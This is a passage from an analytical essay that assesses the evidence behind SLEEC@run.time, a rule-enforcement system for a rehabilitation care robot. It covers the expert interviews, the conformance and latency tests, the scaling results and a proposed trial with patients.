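4. The robot completes the resulting tasks in time.
5. Completing the tasks puts matters right.

The premises form a chain. If the monitor misses a patient's painful knee, it doesn't help her that the enforcer would have computed the right obligation. The evidence for the premises varies a great deal:

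| Premise | Evidence from SLEEC@run.time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The rules capture what matters | Interviews with four academics | Patients, nurses, physicians, lawyers |
| The conditions are true | None, because a program supplied them | Any test of the robot's perception |
| The obligations match the rules | 750 matches in 750 random cases | A test of whether the rules are good |
| The robot completes the tasks in time | One rule demonstrated on a humanoid; measured delays up to the arrival of the obligation | The other eight rules, time limits, repeated trials |
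| Completing the tasks puts matters right | None, because the definitions assume it | Any measure of how people fared |

### Four interviews about nine rules

Two members of the team interviewed four experts individually, for 60 to 90 minutes each. For each rule, they asked whether it was correct and would reduce unethical behaviour, whether the team had linked it to the right principles, and whether its labels (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) fitted. At the end they asked whether any rules were missing.

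All four experts work in computer science or closely related fields and have published on SLEEC rules. GSSI Robotics lists their specialities as logic-based AI, the testing of ethically aware systems, formal verification and privacy technology. The team chose them partly for their availability and "prior collaboration with the research team".

The interviews changed the rules. In the first version of rule S1, which covers starting a training session, the last exception dealt with physical discomfort. Two experts helped turn it into the exception about asking permission to keep the door open, and one of them proposed the companion rules S1a and S1b. Rule S2a, which covers a patient who complains of being tired, also came from an expert's suggestion.

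The experts disagreed about the exception in S3, which withholds a patient's data. The team had linked it to the patient's autonomy. One expert argued that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserves autonomy. The team followed the first expert's view and removed the link.

This changed only the annotation, so the robot behaves as it did before. But the disagreement could matter later, for example if a patient wants the robot to show her readings to the man in the next bed, who has no authorisation. Under S3, the robot refuses. If the exception exists to protect her autonomy, her wish should probably be enough to authorise him. If it exists because of a law, someone has to find out what the law allows, and none of the four experts was a lawyer.

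The team revised the rules between interviews, so the later experts reviewed revised versions. The last expert suggested only minor adjustments, but when the interviews ended, the last exception in S1 was still faulty and S5 had a gap for a patient who is awake while her blood sugar falls. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a given fault, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and a diabetes nurse might well have asked about the patient in S5.

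The team did not interview nurses, patients, relatives, physicians or physiotherapists. In their conference paper, De Sanctis and colleagues write that ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and other domain experts should draw up SLEEC rules together, but they leave the involvement of different stakeholders to future work. In the longer paper, they list possible gaps in the rules and the experts' subjective opinions as threats to validity. They rely on the iterative method and the interviews themselves to address both threats, but these would help little if the problem was the choice of people to interview.

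Consulting users would not have been enough either. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, the developers of the assistive robot ALMI defined its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. ALMI's original rules still stopped it from calling for help when a person was unconscious, and only a formal check exposed this.

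Other researchers have begun to consult the people the care robot's team left out. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compares the views of caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile on four kinds of robot: those that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. The study also includes open-ended questions about ethics. It separates the four kinds because people may judge a robot that carries supplies by different standards from one that monitors a patient. The rehabilitation robot does both, so its rules may need to satisfy both sets of standards.

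*Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot* surveyed 475 nursing students, 107 of whom already had jobs. They agreed strongly that a robot for older people should be customisable (a mean score of 4.4) and that its users should be able to choose some functions and disable others (4.0). They mostly doubted that older people are prepared to interact with a robot (1.9). None of the nine SLEEC rules lets a patient switch off a function such as glucose monitoring. The survey measured attitudes, not experience with such a robot, but it raises the question of whether the rules should let patients do this, which four computer scientists did not raise.

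### What 750 matching cases show

In the main tests, a program called the test runner replaced the robot's perception. It sent conditions with random values to the monitor and logged the tasks it received back. It ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which the team chose partly to keep a robot's own perception from influencing the simulated conditions.

Simulating perception was a sensible way to test the enforcer, because a wrong obligation could not be the result of a bad camera image. However, the tests therefore provide no evidence about perception, where small errors in several conditions add up. De Sanctis and colleagues list the controlled environment among the threats to validity, but not the simulated perception.

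The evidence for the premise about computing obligations is strong. Each test case came with a list of expected obligations, and the software's output matched the list in all 750 cases. With no failures in 750 cases, the true failure rate is below 0.4% with 95% confidence, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases.

Random cases also reach the less common clauses. The nurse alert in S2 occurs only at training time and when four conditions have particular values. If the generator chose evenly among four times of day (the real number may differ), one case in 64 would trigger the alert. About 12 of 750 cases would then trigger it, and the chance of missing the clause would be less than one in 100,000.

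However, the expected obligations came from the same rules that the software was running. The tests therefore measure conformance, meaning agreement between the software and the written rules. They cannot reveal a bad rule, because a bad rule produces the same bad answer on both sides of the comparison. Here is how three of the faults described earlier would fare, supposing that somebody tested ALMI's original rules in the same way:

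| Situation | Expected answer, taken from the rule | Software's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI finds an unconscious person on the floor | Do not call for help | Do not call for help | Pass |
| A patient has finished her squats and her knee hurts | Show the next exercise | Show the next exercise | Pass |
| A patient is awake at lunch and at risk of hypoglycaemia | Remind her to eat | Remind her to eat | Pass |

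Running more cases would not help, because a million random cases would produce many thousands of passes for the patient with the sore knee. The expected answers would have to come from people who hadn't read the rules. Nurses could read short descriptions of situations on the ward and write down what the robot should do, and the team could compare their answers with the software's output. Some mismatches would come from unclear descriptions or disagreement among the nurses, but the mismatch over the sore knee would probably have neither cause.

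The 750 matches show that the right tasks reached the test runner. The tests involved no patient whose situation could have improved, so the matches cannot show that the robot returned to the "respectful" region either.

### How far the robot moves before the obligation arrives

The team measured the delay from the moment when the test runner simulated a condition to the moment when it received the obligation. At 1 metre per second, a robot travels 1 millimetre per millisecond, which makes the times easy to convert:

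| Part of the system | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Distance during the mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model on its server | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms | 1.7 mm |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms | 4.4 cm |
| Whole enforcement subsystem | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms | 7.6 cm |

In the slowest case that produced an obligation, the robot would have moved 10.4 centimetres during the measured delay. This delay hardly matters for most of the care robot's duties. The camera takes longer to establish that a patient has stopped exercising rather than paused between squats, and a nurse takes far longer to arrive. But the measured delay excludes the time to recognise a situation and to carry out the task, so it is only a small part of the robot's reaction time.

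The enforcer's maximum of 297 milliseconds is higher than the whole subsystem's maximum of 104 because the subsystem's delay counts only steps that produced an obligation, and the slowest steps produced none. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that these steps did not delay the robot. Most of the slow steps came at the start of a run, while the server was warming up, which the team lists as a threat to validity. But on a ward, the first change after a restart could be a patient in pain. The robot might then take about 0.3 seconds to get its obligation and move 30 centimetres in the meantime, so 104 milliseconds isn't a reliable upper limit. Running a few dummy steps before each session should mostly solve this.

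The enforcement subsystem ran on a Dell workstation with an Intel Xeon processor. The TurtleBot's own computer, a small, cheap Raspberry Pi 4B, ran only the test runner, so the set-up was less demanding than the team's description of it as a worst case suggests. The two computers were connected by Wi-Fi, and a message took 3.4 milliseconds on average to go out and back. A hospital network full of other devices could be slower, and so could an enforcer that ran on the robot's own computer.

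The team also ran 250 cases with every component on a 2020 MacBook Pro and reported an average delay of 0.113 milliseconds. The unit is probably wrong, because the rule model alone took more than ten times as long on the workstation. An average of 0.113 seconds would fit the other results.

### Larger rule sets

To test how the delay grows with more rules, the team generated 110 artificial models with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. They ran 50 random cases on each, 5,500 in all. The delay from the rule model grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. The best-fitting exponent was 2.07, so doubling the number of clauses multiplies this delay by about 4.2.

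Real rule sets are small enough that the growth in computing time does not matter. The largest that De Sanctis and colleagues found in the literature, for a self-driving car, has 39 rules with about 1.5 clauses each. An artificial model of similar size took about 15 milliseconds. At around 300 clauses, the time was roughly 300 milliseconds, and the fitted exponent suggests well over a second at 600. The researchers note that the fit depends on which models they generated and on a few unusually slow measurements, but they compared several types of curve, and a quadratic fitted closely.

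The care robot's model can represent only one patient. For a ward with several, the quadratic growth would make separate models much faster than one combined model, at least if the server handled several requests efficiently. With 20 patients, a combined model would contain 20 copies of the 23 clauses, or 460 clauses, and would take about 0.7 seconds by the fitted exponent. Running 20 separate models one after another, at 1.68 milliseconds each, would take about 34 milliseconds, plus the time for 20 requests to the server.

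### One rule on a humanoid robot

The main evidence for the premise about completing tasks is a demonstration of rule S2 on the humanoid robot ARI. ARI's tablet displays exercises such as jumping jacks and push-ups. The robot asks the user whether to rest, stop or continue, and suspends the session when the rule requires it. This shows that the executor can get a real robot to perform the obligations in S2.

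The demonstration does not show how reliably the robot does what the rules require. De Sanctis and colleagues call it a proof of concept and do not report how many attempts were made or how many failed. The prototype also has no time limits yet, so the demonstration cannot show that the robot acts in time. S2 mostly requires speaking, displaying and sending messages. Far more can go wrong when a robot has to close a door or deliver a meal, because it must move through a room full of people.

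The University of York describes separate tests of such physical tasks with a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. In a home-like setting, the robot fetched objects and moved between several places while sharing the space with a person. The tests examined safe planning and did not involve ethical rules, but a trial of the care robot could build on them.

### How people respond to what the rules require

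The last premise depends on how the people around the robot react. S4 requires the robot to explain why a patient can't eat between meals, and S3 requires it to explain why a visitor can't have the patient's readings. If the explanation leaves the patient humiliated or the visitor furious, the robot has fulfilled its obligation without resolving the situation.

A limited search turned up no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which patients, carers or bystanders interacted with a robot running SLEEC rules. Several studies do examine particular responses that the rules require.

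In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) simulated a conflict in which a robot had to come close to people to perform a task, but the people wanted to keep their personal space. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and interviews. People trusted the robot more when they had more control over the conflict, but the robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust.

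This favours rules that give the patient a choice, such as asking her permission to keep the door open. It gives less support to S3 and S4, which impose a decision and explain it. An explanation can still be worth giving, since a patient may need it to challenge the decision. But the care robot's designers shouldn't assume that explaining a refusal will make people accept it.

Refusing an unsafe command may damage trust in a robot less than one would expect. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presented 54 people with ten short written scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command. For each scenario, they rated one of three robot responses, chosen at random, on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people, and 6.20 when it refused and proposed a safer alternative. Participants also judged proposing an alternative the safest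 response.

S4 offers an alternative, an approved snack, only if the patient's glucose is low. The result suggests that the robot should offer an alternative in the other cases too, such as asking the nurse whether lunch could come earlier. However, most participants were between 18 and 24, and they read about robots without meeting any. The commands in the study were also unsafe, whereas a hungry patient who asks for a biscuit may find the robot merely officious.

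### An experiment with patients

One experiment could test perception, timely completion and outcomes together. Separate tests could each give good results even if the whole system performs poorly. If the monitor is right in 90% of cases, the robot finishes its task in time in 90% of those, and the finished task resolves the problem in 90% of those, the system succeeds in only about 73% of all cases.

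The setting would probably have to be modest. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) describes a hospital trial in which the ethical approval kept the robot out of the main waiting room, so that patients who did not want to meet it wouldn't feel unwelcome. The robot worked in a side room of less than 20 square metres and could see and hear only people who had signed a consent form. The room was so small that navigation was trivial. Similar limits on the care robot would exclude ordinary visitors, so actors would have to play them.

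Sixty patients could take part, each for one session with real cameras, microphones and smartwatches. For a random half, the enforcement subsystem would work normally. For the others, it would compute and log obligations without sending tasks, so the robot would follow only its ordinary software. A nurse would stay in the room and step in if necessary.

Each session would contain five events. Some would happen anyway, such as a patient stopping early, and the researchers would stage others. For example, an actor would ask for the patient's readings, which would be invented, or the researchers would give the patient a card with instructions to finish her squats and then say that her knee hurts. Nobody should induce low blood sugar for a test, so the researchers would feed in false glucose values, which would leave the glucose sensor untested.

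| Premise | What the researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| The conditions are true | How often the monitor's values match those of two observers, who watch a video that stops before the robot responds |
| The robot completes the tasks in time | The time from the event itself, such as the patient mentioning her knee, to the completed task, such as the nurse receiving the alert |
| Completing the tasks puts matters right | Whether the problem was over ten minutes later, and whether the patient thought that the robot had treated her well |

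Suppose 60% of events end well without enforcement and 80% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 82 independent events in each group. But five events with the same patient are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.2, each group needs 1.8 times as many events, or about 148, which requires 30 patients.

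The comparison would also help show which part of the system was at fault. If the monitor agreed with the observers and the robot carried out its tasks on time, but patients fared no better than those in the other group, the problem would be in the rules themselves. A longer trial would have to follow, because a single session couldn't show whether a patient still responds to the robot's encouragement after hearing it for a month.

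### Why explicit rules may still be worth enforcing

When a visitor to a rehabilitation centre asks a robot for a patient's readings, the robot will respond somehow, even if no rule covers the request. Without SLEEC rules, its response depends on choices scattered through its code or on what a neural network learned in training. The best argument for enforcement compares it with this alternative rather than with a perfectly ethical robot.

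Explicit rules let people find faults before anyone gets hurt. Anyone can find the problem with S5 from the published table of rules by working out what happens to a patient who is awake. If a trained network had the same fault, the centre might discover it only when a patient's blood sugar fell and no nurse came.

Staff can also correct the fault easily by widening two exceptions and uploading the new version, without changing the software for vision, movement or planning. De Sanctis and colleagues stress that separating the rules from this software lets the robot adapt by any method, including machine learning, while the rules remain readable.

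Logs help when something goes wrong anyway. The enforcer already records data for people to inspect. If a patient complains that nobody came about her knee, investigators could compare the logged conditions, obligations and tasks:

- If "physical problem" was false in the log, the monitor missed it.
- If it was true and the rule required an alert, but the enforcer output none, the rule model is faulty.
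- If the enforcer output the alert but no message reached the nurse, the executor or the network failed.
- If "physical problem" was true and the rule required no alert, somebody needs to rewrite the rule.

People may also find this limited role for a machine easier to accept. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 participants about either an AI that makes sure others keep to moral standards or one that makes moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.89 for compliance and 34.47 for decisions. Answers varied widely within both groups, so the difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Participants asked about moral decisions often thought each case was too unusual for a machine. Those asked about compliance gave more weight to the idea that an AI has no selfish reason to relax the standards.

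These advantages have limits. Part of the rules' meaning, such as the temperature that counts as "too warm", is in the code, which a lawyer is unlikely to read. Following a rule can also be worse than having no rule, for example if it makes the robot encourage someone who is in pain. And people may trust a robot too much because it has published ethical rules. A nurse who believes it will call her about low blood sugar may check on her patients less often, although under S5 as printed the robot calls her for only some of them. The centre should keep the nurses' rounds as they were before the robot arrived until a trial shows that they can safely be changed.
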